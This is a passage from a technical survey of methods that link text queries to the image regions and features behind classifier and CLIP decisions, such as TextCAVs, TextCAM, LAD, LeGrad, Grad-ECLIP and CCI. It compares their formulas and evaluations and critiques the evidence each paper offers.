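A different sum works there, in which the class token is the total of what each part of the network added to it. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) showed this for CLIP. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended it to transformers that had no training on text, including DeiT, an ImageNet classifier. The parts are the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens,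 and its MLPs, which process each token separately. A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it read from. If $c_{i,t}$ is what part $i$ added because of token $t$, and $T_i$ is a linear translator for that part, then $e_q\cdot T_i(c_{i,t})$ gives a map over the tokens. Constants in the network's layers belong to no particular token, so Balasubramanian et al. divide them evenly among the tokens, which has the same effect as $b$ above.

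Their method trains a separate translator for each part, and a comparison on DeiT suggests that this works better than sharing one. For each part, they used the classifier's own class weights to find the ten ImageNet classes that best describe that part's output. They then translated the output into CLIP's space and found the ten best class names there. With one shared translator, as in Text-To-Concept, an average of 8 percent of the descriptions matched. Separate translators raised this to 15.5 percent, and adding a penalty that keeps each translator close to a pure rotation raised it to 18.5 percent. All three figures are low, though near misses didn't count as matches.

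Maps made with Text-To-Concept may have the same problem. Moayeri and colleagues fit their translator on whole images, but a map applies it to individual places. The DeiT result may not carry over, because it concerns attention heads rather than places. But it shows that a translator can describe a sum correctly while misdescribing its parts. The contributions in the formula add up exactly whether or not $T(f_i)$ describes place $i$ well.

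Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their maps by using them to separate objects from the background. On DeiT, the maps classified 77 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 65 percent for Grad-CAM. The queries were ImageNet classes, so the test gives little evidence about phrases outside the label set. The method also covers only the direct contributions of the last few layers, and it doesn't split up convolutional blocks, which make up most of a ResNet. The tokens are those that enter a given layer, and earlier layers have mixed information from different patches into them.

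Some recent work avoids the problem by using CLIP to locate concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) makes 49 copies of the image, each with a circle drawn at a different point of a 7 by 7 grid. It encodes each copy with CLIP and compares it with the text for a concept. Because this step doesn't use the classifier's features, the resulting map alone is evidence about the photo as CLIP represents it, not about the classifier.

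### Moving the text instead

One can also translate the phrase into the classifier's space and leave the classifier's features unchanged. Moayeri and colleagues tried a translator from CLIP's space into the classifier's and found it less effective, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than those of most of the models they studied. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) based their method, *TextCAVs*, on this kind of translation.

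Open-Vocabulary Attribution Maps trains two linear layers, $h$ from CLIP to the classifier and $g$ from the classifier to CLIP. Part of the loss is the squared error of both translations on images, as in Text-To-Concept. The rest penalises round trips that don't return to their starting point, so that $g(h(e))$ has to be close to $e$. This second part is needed for sentences because the classifier has no features to compare a translated sentence with, but the sentence can still be translated back and compared with the original. The concept vector for a query is $v_q=h(e_q)$.

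This generally gives a different result from the translator in the other direction. Text-To-Concept's map depends on the vector $We_q$. Suppose the classifier's first channel always has ten times the value of CLIP's first number, while the second channel equals CLIP's second number. The translator to CLIP divides the first channel by ten, and the translator from CLIP multiplies by ten. For the text vector (0.6, 0.8), $We_q$ is (0.06, 0.8) but $h(e_q)$ is (6, 0.8). The first vector is right for measuring how well features match the query, because it corrects for the difference in scale. The second gives the direction in which the classifier's features move when the CLIP vector moves towards the query. The two agree if the translator is a pure rotation, which the penalty of Balasubramanian and colleagues favours.

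Nicolson and colleagues want the second vector because they measure sensitivity, the rate at which a class score changes as the features move along $v_q$. With a linear classification layer, this rate doesn't depend on the image, so the method needs no photos after training. It ranks phrases for each class rather than producing a map. For the ImageNet class "bullfrog", a ResNet-50 was most sensitive to "american bullfrog", "green frog" and "boreal toad".

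The plausible words in such lists are weak evidence, since a translator trained with CLIP would tend to place images of frogs near the word "frog" anyway. In a stronger test, Nicolson and colleagues trained two classifiers on chest X-rays. The first used the original data. For the second, they removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so every remaining training case of collapsed lung included a device. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports and examined the top 50 for this diagnosis. The number about support devices rose from 13 with the first classifier to 44 with the second, while the share relevant to the diagnosis fell from 56 to 4 percent.

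The researchers had planted the bias themselves, so they knew the right answer, and the method found it. The 13 sentences for the normal classifier are harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues give three possible reasons for such results but couldn't tell which was responsible: the classifier may really use unexpected features, the translation may be imperfect, or the gradients may be noisy.

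Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, need neither CLIP nor images to fit their translator. They start from the classification layer, where every class already has a name and a row of weights. A text encoder with no training on images encodes "an image of a tench" (a freshwater fish), and a small network learns to turn the result into the row of weights for "tench". With $s_c$ for the text vector of class $c$ and $w^c$ for its row of weights, the loss is

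$$\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\mathrm{MLP}(s_c),\,w^c\big)\Big).$$

ImageNet provides only 1,000 examples for training a network to predict classifier weights from text, and training takes about ten seconds. Given a new phrase such as "animal", the network estimates the row of weights that the classifier doesn't have. These estimated weights are used to rank descriptions and write explanations. Using them in place of the class weights in CAM would also give a map.

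To test the estimated rows, Sammani and Deligiannis trained on 900 classes and tested on images of the other 100. For ResNet-50, the estimated rows gave the right answer out of all 1,000 classes for 33 percent of these images, compared with 13 percent for an earlier method. That is far above chance, but more accurate classifiers often did worse. BEiT-L/16, a large transformer, scored 11 percent. Held-out classes are also fairly easy queries because they are the same sort of thing as the training classes. Queries such as "smile" and "wooden" are a different sort of thing, and the classifier has no rows of weights for them to check the estimates against.

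The explanations are also difficult to judge because Sammani and Deligiannis use the same measure to select and evaluate them. They generate several candidates for each image and keep the one with the best CLIP-Score, which measures how well a text fits an image. They then use CLIP-Score to compare their method with others, which gives theirs an advantage. To avoid this problem, they also generated an image from each explanation and compared it with the original. For ResNet-50, the difference was 0.706, compared with 0.716 for the best competing method (lower is better). In one case, the explanations suggested a pattern that could be checked in the training data. They linked "jellyfish" with glowing, and most of the jellyfish in ImageNet's training images do glow.

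### Training on the classifier's own answers

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that Text-To-Concept ignores what the classifier does with its features. Its translator is trained only to match CLIP's vectors, without using the classifier's probabilities for the 1,000 classes. They also warn that methods based on CLIP can inherit its biases, such as its tendency to be misled by written words in images. This risk seems limited for Text-To-Concept, because the translator receives only the classifier's features and so can be misled by writing only if those features represent it.

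Their alternative, TextUnlock, sends the pooled feature through a small network into the space of an ordinary text encoder. There it computes $s_c$, the cosine with the sentence "an image of a {class}", for each class. If $o_c$ is the probability that the original classifier gives to class $c$ for the same image, the loss is

$$-\sum_{c}o_c\,\log\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j}}.$$

The loss is lowest when the new probabilities equal the old ones. Training needs images but no labels, because the targets are the original classifier's probabilities, including its mistakes and the way it splits probability between similar classes. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points across about 40 classifiers. For ResNet-50, it fell from 76.13 to 75.80 percent.

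However, TextUnlock's translator is not affine, so an image's score can't be divided among the places in it. Suppose two places have the values −1 and 1 in some channel, and the network replaces negative values with zero. Averaging first gives 0, while applying the network first and then averaging gives 0.5. One can still run the translator on each place and draw the results as a map, as with DeViL, but the values won't add up to the image's score. The network of Sammani and Deligiannis isn't affine either, but it processes only the text, so its scores can be divided among places.

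| Method | What it translates | Training material | Score splits over places (with average pooling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-To-Concept | Features into CLIP's space | Images | Yes |
| TextCAVs | CLIP text vectors into feature space | Images and texts | Yes |
| Zero-shot explanations | Text vectors into class weights | Class names and class weights | Yes |
| TextUnlock | Features into a text encoder's space | Images, class names and the classifier's outputs | No |

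The small loss of accuracy shows that TextUnlock places images correctly relative to 1,000 class names. It doesn't show the same for words such as "snow" or "smile", which were not among the training targets. An experiment by Moayeri and colleagues gives some reason for concern. They trained a second version of their linear translator to classify images by class name instead of matching CLIP's image vectors. This version did about 5 percent better than the original on tasks close to ImageNet, but about 11 percent worse on unrelated tasks such as naming textures, colours and shapes. Their explanation is that training on class names lets the translator discard whatever doesn't help tell the classes apart. TextUnlock differs in several ways, most importantly by learning from the classifier's full probabilities rather than from single labels, which may preserve more information. But its training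 also rewards only what affects the class scores, and most open-vocabulary queries are about something other than those classes.

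## How can words be attached to the image regions behind a class decision?

A query map locates a given phrase in the image. Someone who wants to understand a classifier's answer often has a region and needs a word for it. For example, the class map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat but provides no word for the evidence there, perhaps its stripes. Several methods find words for such regions, and they differ in which component supplies the location and which supplies the word.

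### Naming a single filter

An early method, LaViSE, names filters instead of classes. A filter is the part of a convolutional layer that computes one channel. Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, first train a translator on photos in which people have marked and named the objects. They take the feature map of a photo and set everything outside one object to zero. From the rest, the translator has to produce a vector $\hat v$ close to the object's name in GloVe, a collection of word vectors computed from large amounts of text. For an object with the name $t$, the loss is

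$$\sum_{c\neq t}\max\big(0,\;1-v_t\cdot\hat v+v_c\cdot\hat v\big),$$

where $v_t$ is the vector of the right name and $v_c$ that of a wrong one. It reaches zero only if the right name beats every wrong name by a margin of 1.

Yang and colleagues found that the translator did very poorly when they gave it only one filter's channel, possibly because many filters represent a concept together. To apply it to one filter, they therefore keep all channels but multiply each by the cosine similarity between its activation map and the chosen filter's. This weakens channels that respond in different places from the filter. They repeat this for the images that activate the filter most and keep the most frequent words.

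For the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, human raters judged the top word correct for 46 percent of filters. This fell to 10 percent when the translator received the whole feature map, and was 37 percent when it received all channels but only at the locations where the filter responds strongly. Most of the gain over the whole feature map therefore comes from restricting the input to those locations. A word obtained this way describes what all the channels register there, so it is weaker evidence about the filter itself. In another network, a filter with the top word "white" also received "baseball" and "sleeve".

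GloVe contains 400,000 words, so LaViSE can output names that were not in its training data. Yang and colleagues give the example of a dataset that labels "football" but not "stadium" or "referee". GloVe puts these words near each other because they occur in similar texts. This lets LaViSE output the new words, but it could also output "referee" when the features respond only to a ball.

As a control, Yang and colleagues applied LaViSE to a network with random weights. The share of correct concepts that appeared among the top five words fell from 22.6 to 0.9 percent, so the words depend on what the network has learned. The control can't rule out the "referee" problem, because a random network doesn't detect the ball either.

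### From channels to phrases

TextCAM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from a class activation map, which already gives every channel a weight for the class. What it needs is a description of each channel. For channel $j$, Zhao and colleagues take the 100 images that activate it most and the 100 that activate it least, encode all of them with CLIP, and compute the direction $p_j$ in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups. If $a_j$ is the channel's average activation in the photo and $w_j^c$ its weight for class $c$, the evidence for the class becomes a single CLIP vector:

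$$T_c=\sum_j w_j^c\,a_j\,p_j.$$

In a network like ResNet-50, channel $j$ adds exactly $w_j^c a_j$ to the score for class $c$, so each channel's description is weighted in proportion to the channel's effect on that score.

TextCAM then looks for a few phrases whose CLIP vectors add up to roughly $T_c$. With the phrase vectors as the columns of a matrix $E$, and the amount of each phrase in $\omega$, it minimises

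$$\tfrac12\|T_c-E\omega\|^2+\alpha\|\omega\|_1+\beta\,\omega^{\top}G\,\omega\qquad(\omega\ge 0).$$

The first term rewards a close match and the second keeps most amounts at zero. $G$ contains the similarities between different phrases, so the third term discourages using near-synonyms such as "striped" and "stripy" together.

Finally, TextCAM assigns each channel to exactly one of the chosen phrases and draws a class activation map from each phrase's group of channels. The maps therefore add up to the original class map, as long as negative values are kept. For a photo of an American egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different regions.

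The location therefore comes from the classifier, while the word comes from CLIP's encoding of 200 other images. CLIP encodes these images whole, which is a weakness. If a channel responds to water, and most of the images with water also show egrets, $p_j$ may point towards "feathered", and the map for "feathered" would then highlight the water.

Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM on the two small classifiers, one for shape and one for colour, whose Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical. The images were CLEVR scenes, which are computer-generated and contain simple solids, and TextCAM had to choose among "red", "blue", "yellow", "cube", "ball" and "cylinder". On 100 images per classifier, it always chose the correct shape for the shape classifier and the correct colour for the colour classifier, even with yellow cylinders in the scene as distractors. Both classifiers use the same features, so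 only their weights can have caused the difference in words. However, the correct word was always the name of the correct class, so a method that just printed the classifier's answer would have done equally well whenever the classifier was right. The test therefore can't show whether TextCAM would find the stripes behind "tiger cat".

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained separate networks on different kinds of pictures and applied TextCAM with a vocabulary of 590 words for colours, shapes and textures instead of class names. The networks for sketches and quick drawings received mostly shape words, while the one for clip art received relatively more colour words. This is expected, but TextCAM normally describes channels using images from the network's own training data, so CLIP can detect little colour difference between two groups of pencil sketches, whatever the network has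 learned.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, object to descriptions of whole images for a related reason. For a photo that a classifier labelled as a cat, Text-To-Concept gave "cushions", which were visible but had little to do with the classification. Their method, TEXTER, picks the six features that contribute most to the class score and generates a synthetic image that activates them strongly. It passes this image through the classifier, maps the resulting features into CLIP's space with an affine translator, and selects the nearest phrases from a list written for the photo and its predicted class. For the cat, this gave "whisker spots". TEXTER outputs a few phrases and the synthetic image, but no heatmap of the photo.

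The evidence that TEXTER's phrases are better is fairly weak. Yamauchi and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between each method's phrases and TEXTER's synthetic images. For ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, Text-To-Concept 0.207 and a random choice of phrases 0.205. But only TEXTER selected its phrases to match those images.

### Fitting the classifier's features to CLIP's maps

CLIP has a larger role in Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method of *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. A language model proposes 25 short concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers". CLIP then maps each concept using copies of the image marked with red circles. LAD uses the classifier only afterwards, in non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones.

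The large table $\bar A$ contains the classifier's features for a set of images from one class, with a row for every place in every image and a column for every channel. Ordinary factorisation learns both smaller tables from the data, and someone then has to work out what the resulting factors mean. LAD fixes one table, $S$, to CLIP's similarities, with a row for every place and a column for every concept. It fits only the other table, $W$:

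$$\bar A\approx SW^{\top},\qquad \min_{W\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\,\big\|\bar A-SW^{\top}\big\|^2.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, the pattern of channel activity that goes with one of CLIP's maps. Suppose there are only two places and two channels. CLIP gives the first place 1 for "pointy ears" and 0 for "whiskers", and the second place the reverse. If the features are (4, 1) at the first place and (1, 3) at the second, then "pointy ears" gets the vector (4, 1) and "whiskers" gets (1, 3).

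To explain a new image, LAD keeps $W$ and looks for the amounts that best rebuild the image's own features:

$$\min_{\hat S\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\,\big\|\hat S W^{\top}-\bar A\big\|^2.$$

A place with features (8, 2) gets 2 for "pointy ears" and 0 for "whiskers". This step doesn't use CLIP, so the final heatmap can differ from the one CLIP would produce. LAD uses CLIP's maps only to match names to patterns of features, and the classifier's features then determine where each name applies.

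The heatmap also depends on the other concepts in the list, because all the concepts together have to account for the same features. If the list also contained "furry ears" with the vector (4, 1), any division of the 2 between the two kinds of ears would fit equally well. A Text-To-Concept map doesn't have this problem because it is computed separately for each query.

### What does a good reconstruction show?

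If the classifier affects LAD through how well the concepts rebuild its features, the quality of that reconstruction should be informative. The paper passes the rebuilt features through the original classification layer and checks whether the predicted class changes. For a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes, it stayed the same in practically every case. But this test is easy to pass because LAD handles one class at a time, and a single vector, the average of the class's features, would probably preserve most of the predictions too.

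The reconstruction also doesn't depend on the names being right. If CLIP had confused ears with whiskers in the example above, the two columns of $S$ would have swapped, and so would those of $W$. Their product, and therefore the reconstruction, would be the same, but "whiskers" would highlight the ears.

The main evidence for the role of language is an ablation that learns $S$ by ordinary factorisation instead of taking it from CLIP. The insertion score measures how well the most important concepts restore the prediction, and the deletion score measures how much removing them weakens it.

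| Method | Answers preserved | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD, with $S$ from CLIP | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Ordinary factorisation, with learned $S$ | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The large difference in deletion scores shows that CLIP's maps change which directions LAD finds. The paper concludes that language steers the factorisation towards directions that matter to the classifier, but the ablation doesn't show that the words matter because it has no version with the wrong words. Maps for another class's concepts might do just as well if the benefit comes only from how CLIP's maps cover the image. High deletion scores also don't require language. FACE, a method with unnamed factors that also fits them to the classifier's outputs, scored 0.939 in the same setting.

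Adding more concepts hardly improves the reconstruction. The mean squared error was 1.477 with 10 concepts, 1.483 with 25 and 1.382 with 100. The first ten apparently account for most of what the named concepts can explain about the features, although the deletion score kept rising, from 0.860 to 0.956.

Two further experiments reconstructed the features well but located the concepts poorly. On photos of skin lesions, the rebuilt features preserved all the classifier's answers, but the maps for concepts such as "irregular shape" mostly formed a ring around the lesion. The deletion score was only 0.418, compared with 0.954 on photos of the retina. The paper attributes this to the classifier's reliance on the texture inside the lesion, which the named concepts largely miss.

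On a vision transformer, the rebuilt features preserved 98 percent of the answers, but the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" fell on the rock and water around a crocodile. These maps are clearer evidence of failure than the deletion score of 0.02, which is hard to interpret here because the class token carries information past the patches that the test changes. LAD also draws a map for every concept on the list, even one like "cold blooded" that is an odd thing to look for in a photo.

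### Building a new classifier on concept maps

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) also starts from CLIP's red-circle maps, but it rebuilds those maps from the classifier's features, whereas LAD rebuilds the features from the maps. A linear layer computes the maps in the same way as class activation maps, with a row of weights for each concept instead of each class, and is trained to make them resemble CLIP's. This comes closer to testing the encoding claim, because if the layer reproduces CLIP's map for "whiskers" on new photos, the features must carry something correlated with whiskers.

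The method then averages each concept map and trains a new classification layer on the averages, using the class labels. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the new classifier reached 76.26 percent accuracy, compared with 76.13 for the original. Benou and Riklin Raviv take such results as a sign that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. But the new layer can, in general, reproduce any set of class weights on the original channels, whatever the concepts are called, because there are 4,741 concepts and only 2,048 channels, and every step from the feature map to the class scores is linear. A better test is to allow each class only a small set of concepts. That version reached 75.32 percent, compared with 74.35 for an equally restricted layer on the original channels.

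This new classifier uses the concept maps by design, because its scores depend on nothing else. In one example, it mistook a traffic light for a parking meter. Benou and Riklin Raviv raised the values in the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" around the lights, and the answer changed to "traffic light". The original ResNet-50 doesn't use these concept maps to make its decision, so the example can't show why it would make a similar mistake.

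*CE-FAM* keeps the original classifier and adds a branch trained to match the image vectors of a vision-language model. It weights the classifier's activation maps by the gradient of the branch's score for a concept, much as Grad-CAM does for a class, and measures the concept's contribution by its effect on the class score. Like LAD, it builds the final map from the classifier's activations but needs an outside model to identify which activations correspond to the word.

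| Method | Starts from | What supplies the location | What supplies the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaViSE | A filter | The filter's activation map | A translator trained on marked objects, with GloVe |
| TextCAM | A class | The classifier's channels and class weights | CLIP, from images that activate each channel most and least |
| TEXTER | A class | Nothing (it generates a synthetic image) | A translator to CLIP and a list of phrases |
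| LAD | A class | CLIP during fitting, then the classifier's features | A language model's list, matched to features through CLIP's maps |
| Spatial concept bottleneck (Benou and Riklin Raviv) | A class of the new classifier | Backbone features, through a layer trained on CLIP's maps | A language model's list, matched to features through CLIP's maps |
| CE-FAM | A class | The classifier's activation maps, weighted by the branch's gradients | A branch trained to imitate a vision-language model |

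## What changes when the vision model was itself trained on text?

Most of the methods so far use CLIP as a source of words for some other network. CLIP can also be the network under study, and then a map needs no translator. For an image $x$ and a phrase $q$, CLIP itself computes

$$S_q(x)=\cos\big(F(x),e_q\big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the image vector and $e_q$ the text vector. This score is an output of the model, just as a class score is an output of ResNet-50, except that CLIP has one for every phrase. Grad-CAM can therefore start from $S_q$ for "animal" or "smile".

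With ResNet-50, the ability to locate "animal" may come from the translator, but CLIP was trained with text and needs no added translator. A map that correctly shows what $S_q$ depends on therefore supports a use claim, but only about that score. CLIP classifies a photo by comparing it with a sentence for each class name and picking the class with the highest cosine. It doesn't use the score for "whiskers" to choose between "cat" and "dog", so a map for "whiskers" doesn't explain that choice.

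### Earlier models trained on captions

Models that learn from captions and locate words are older than CLIP. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to discover and localize visual objects with open vocabulary*, took the feature map of a pretrained network and projected the vector $f_i$ of each region into a space shared with word vectors $u_j$. They scored an image $x$ against a caption $t$ with

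$$\mathrm{Sim}(x,t)=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\cos\big(g(f_i),u_j\big),$$

where $g$ is the projection, $a_i$ the importance of a region and $b_j$ the importance of a word. Training pushed the score of each true pair above that of the same image with another caption. The cosines for one word, multiplied by the importance of each region, then gave a map for any word in the caption vocabulary. In a photo of a decorated birthday cake, for example, they could look for the "tree stump".

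In *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations*, Sariyildiz, Perez and Larlus (2020) trained a network to predict a hidden word in a caption with the help of the image. The network's attention map shows which parts of the image it attends to when predicting that word, and the map changes when a different word is hidden. The method needs a caption with a missing word, so a user can't get a map by typing in a word alone.

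In the model of Ye and colleagues, the score of the whole image is a weighted sum of the cosines at its regions. Training on captions therefore also trains the cosine at each region, a property CLIP lacks.

### Patch similarity and whole-image attribution

CLIP ViT-B/16 divides a photo into 14 by 14 patches but compares only the final class token with the text. The 196 final patch vectors can go through the same projection $\mathcal L$ as the class token, so it is tempting to draw a map from their similarities to the phrase,

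$$P_i=\cos\big(\mathcal L(z_i),e_q\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the final vector of patch $i$. But these vectors play no part in the matching score, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, point out. Changing one of them leaves $S_q$ exactly as it was, so training never directly rewarded a patch showing a dog for resembling the word "dog". The final patch vectors are probably not arbitrary, since the last layer applies the same weights to them as to the class token, but nothing forces them to match the text.

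Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, found that background patches and large areas of a single colour were often much more similar to the text query than patches showing objects. They tentatively suggest that the network uses patches with little content to store information from elsewhere in the image, which the class token then collects. Replacing each patch's similarity $P_i$ with $1-P_i$ gave a map that picked out objects. In their example photo, however, this map hardly changed between a query about a blanket and one about a computer. Someone who tried only "computer" would have seen the computer highlighted and might have wrongly concluded that the map was responding to the word.

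The alternative is to start from the whole-image score and trace it back to the patches. Yu and colleagues did this by splitting the class token into the amounts each patch contributed through attention in the last few layers, much like the decomposition of CLIP described earlier. The resulting map moved from the blanket to the computer when the query changed.

Some patch-similarity methods avoid the final patch vectors. MaskCLIP uses the value vectors of the last attention layer, which the class token combines across patches. CLIPSurgery changes the architecture to get cleaner similarities. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both methods can locate the concept in a phrase, but object that a patch can resemble the phrase without influencing the score much.

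The two kinds of map can disagree even when both work perfectly. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) gives an example in which CLIP correctly recognised a bird called a water ouzel by relying on the surrounding water. A patch-similarity map for "water ouzel" should highlight the bird, which the words describe, while a whole-image attribution map should highlight the water, because the score depends on it.

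### LeGrad: the effect of paying more attention

In an attention layer, token $i$ collects a weighted sum of value vectors, $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, in which the weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention map. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, ask how a text score would respond to changes in these weights. For each layer $l$, they average all the tokens and take the dot product of this average $\bar z^{\,l}$ with the text vector, which gives a score $s^l=\bar z^{\,l}\cdot e_q$. They then compute the gradient of $s^l$ with respect to the layer's attention map, replace negative values by zero, and average over the $H$ attention heads, the $n+1$ tokens that do the reading, and the $L$ layers:

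$$E_j=\frac1L\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h,i}\Big(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,i,j}}\Big)^{+}.$$

Finally, they leave out the class token's own value and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1.

For a single head, the derivative works out as

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j .$$

This is how fast the score would rise if token $i$ read slightly more from patch $j$. It isn't multiplied by the current weight $A_{ij}$, which helps because CLIP's raw attention tends to peak at a few background patches, and methods that multiply by attention reproduce those peaks. But a patch can also get a high value when its attention weight is near zero, because LeGrad measures the score's sensitivity to attention rather than the patch's contribution to the score.

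The score $s^l$ also differs somewhat from the one CLIP was trained on, because it averages a layer's patch vectors together with the class token, while CLIP compares only the final class token with text. So although LeGrad uses gradients, it relies partly on vectors that training never matched to captions.

The best number of layers to use also depends on the model. When Bousselham and colleagues erased pixels in the order given by the maps, the small ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while larger models benefited from more. Among three models they compared with the same architecture but different training data, the last layer contributed most in OpenAI's CLIP and the second to last in MetaCLIP.

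In SigLIP, a related model, a separate attention step draws on all the final patch vectors, so these vectors do affect the score. For such models, LeGrad applies this step to every layer and differentiates the resulting score with respect to the step's attention map.

### Grad-ECLIP: the last layer and the actual score

Grad-ECLIP differentiates $S_q$ itself and, for images, uses only the last layer. The class token's attention output there is

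$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\Big(\frac{q_{\mathrm{cls}}\cdot k_i}{\sqrt C}\Big),$$

where $q_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the class token's query vector, $k_i$ the key vector of patch $i$, and $C$ their length. With the gradient $w=\partial S_q/\partial o$ as channel weights, the layer's part of the score is approximately

$$w\cdot o=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot v_i),$$

so patch $i$ has the share $a_i(w\cdot v_i)$. The factor $w\cdot v_i$ is the same kind of derivative that LeGrad uses, here only for the class token.

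Zhao and colleagues don't draw this share, because the softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few patches. They replace $a_i$ by $\lambda_i$, which is $q_{\mathrm{cls}}\cdot k_i$ rescaled so that the lowest value in the image is 0 and the highest is 1. The map is

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c v_{ic}\Big).$$

An invented example shows how much this changes. Suppose the scaled products $q_{\mathrm{cls}}\cdot k_i/\sqrt C$ are 10, 6 and 0 for three patches.

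| Patch | $w\cdot v_i$ | Softmax weight | Share $a_i(w\cdot v_i)$ | $\lambda_i$ | Grad-ECLIP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 2.0 | 0.982 | 1.964 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Dog's flank | 1.8 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 | 0 | 0 |

The flank looks about half as important as the face in the map, but its share of the score is less than 2 percent of the face's. The map covers the dog better, but its values no longer add up to the score.

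Grad-ECLIP also changes the model slightly. CLIP's last layer has 12 attention heads, each with its own softmax, but Zhao and colleagues compute the layer with a single head when they draw a map. With the original heads, the maps also highlighted surrounding context. They interpret the single-head map as showing the most important information, but the unmodified CLIP may use that context. They also criticise other methods for altering CLIP's structure, which they say makes explanations less interpretable, and this objection partly applies to Grad-ECLIP.

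### Hiding groups of patches

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), the method of Agarwal and colleagues, uses no gradients. It sorts the patches of an image into groups with similar vectors, using k-means clustering, a standard algorithm for this. Their illustrations use seven groups. CCI then hides one group at a time. In every layer and head, it sets the attention values for the group's patches to $-\infty$ before the softmax, so their weights become zero and no token can read from them. If $s$ is the original similarity to the phrase and $s_k$ the similarity without group $k$, the map is

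$$\Delta s_k=s-s_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j\Delta s_j},\qquad M=\sum_k w_k m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 on the group's patches and 0 elsewhere.

Hiding a region measures how the score changes without it, which a gradient can only estimate. Hiding whole groups also helps with repeated objects. If a photo shows two dogs, hiding one may barely change the score because the other is still visible, but k-means will probably put both in the same group. However, the groups have the same outlines for every query, and if one contains both a dog and its leash, the method can't separate the two.

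The formula can also go wrong when hiding a region raises the score. With changes of 0.05, −0.04 and −0.03, the sum is −0.02 and the weights become −2.5, 2 and 1.5. The region that supports the phrase most gets the lowest weight. This reversal is more likely when the phrase doesn't fit the image, because most regions may then count against it.

CCI's maps can help explain a model's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues compared the maps with outlines of the objects and attributed only 9.1 percent of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to the background. Confusions between classes that look alike, such as two species of ape, made up 46.6 percent.

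### Which maps predict CLIP's behaviour?

*Concept Regions Matter* compares CCI with earlier methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. Its deletion test replaces a map's highest-ranked pixels with noise, half a percent of the image at a time, and averages CLIP's accuracy over 100 steps. The insertion test reveals the same pixels on a blank picture. Lower results are better for deletion and higher results for insertion. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, with the correct class name as the query, and top-5 image retrieval on COCO, a collection of captioned photos.

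| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | COCO deletion | COCO insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.350 | 0.222 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.284 | 0.295 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.365 | 0.294 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.267 | 0.320 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.106 | 0.351 |

CCI has the best score in every column, by a wide margin on deletion. It has some advantage on that test because it ranks regions by what happens when they are hidden, and the test removes them in a similar way. The figures for the older methods match those in the Grad-ECLIP paper apart from rounding, which suggests that Agarwal and colleagues reused them. In that case, the comparison is fair only if both papers replaced the deleted pixels in the same way.

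Neither paper includes LeGrad. In its own deletion test, which erased up to 90 percent of the pixels, LeGrad scored 13.97 on a ViT-B/16, almost the same as the text-based decomposition of CLIP at 14.26. That test used a differently trained CLIP and a different deletion range, so we can't tell from these scores whether LeGrad is better than Grad-ECLIP or CCI.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether maps help people predict which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. The 34 participants' accuracy rose from 67.6 percent without maps to 80.0 percent with them. But everyone saw the five images without maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

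### Colour words and other attributes

If a map shows what CLIP's score depends on, it can also show which words CLIP connects with the right objects. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Grad-ECLIP on 50 CLEVR scenes. They used queries such as "red object", "sphere object", "rubber object", "small object" and "left object", and compared each map with a mask of the objects matching the query.

| Attribute | Cosine between map and mask | Correlation |
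|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.665 | 0.042 |
| Shape | 0.596 | 0.022 |
| Material | 0.577 | 0.015 |
| Size | 0.465 | 0.010 |
| Location | 0.276 | 0.011 |

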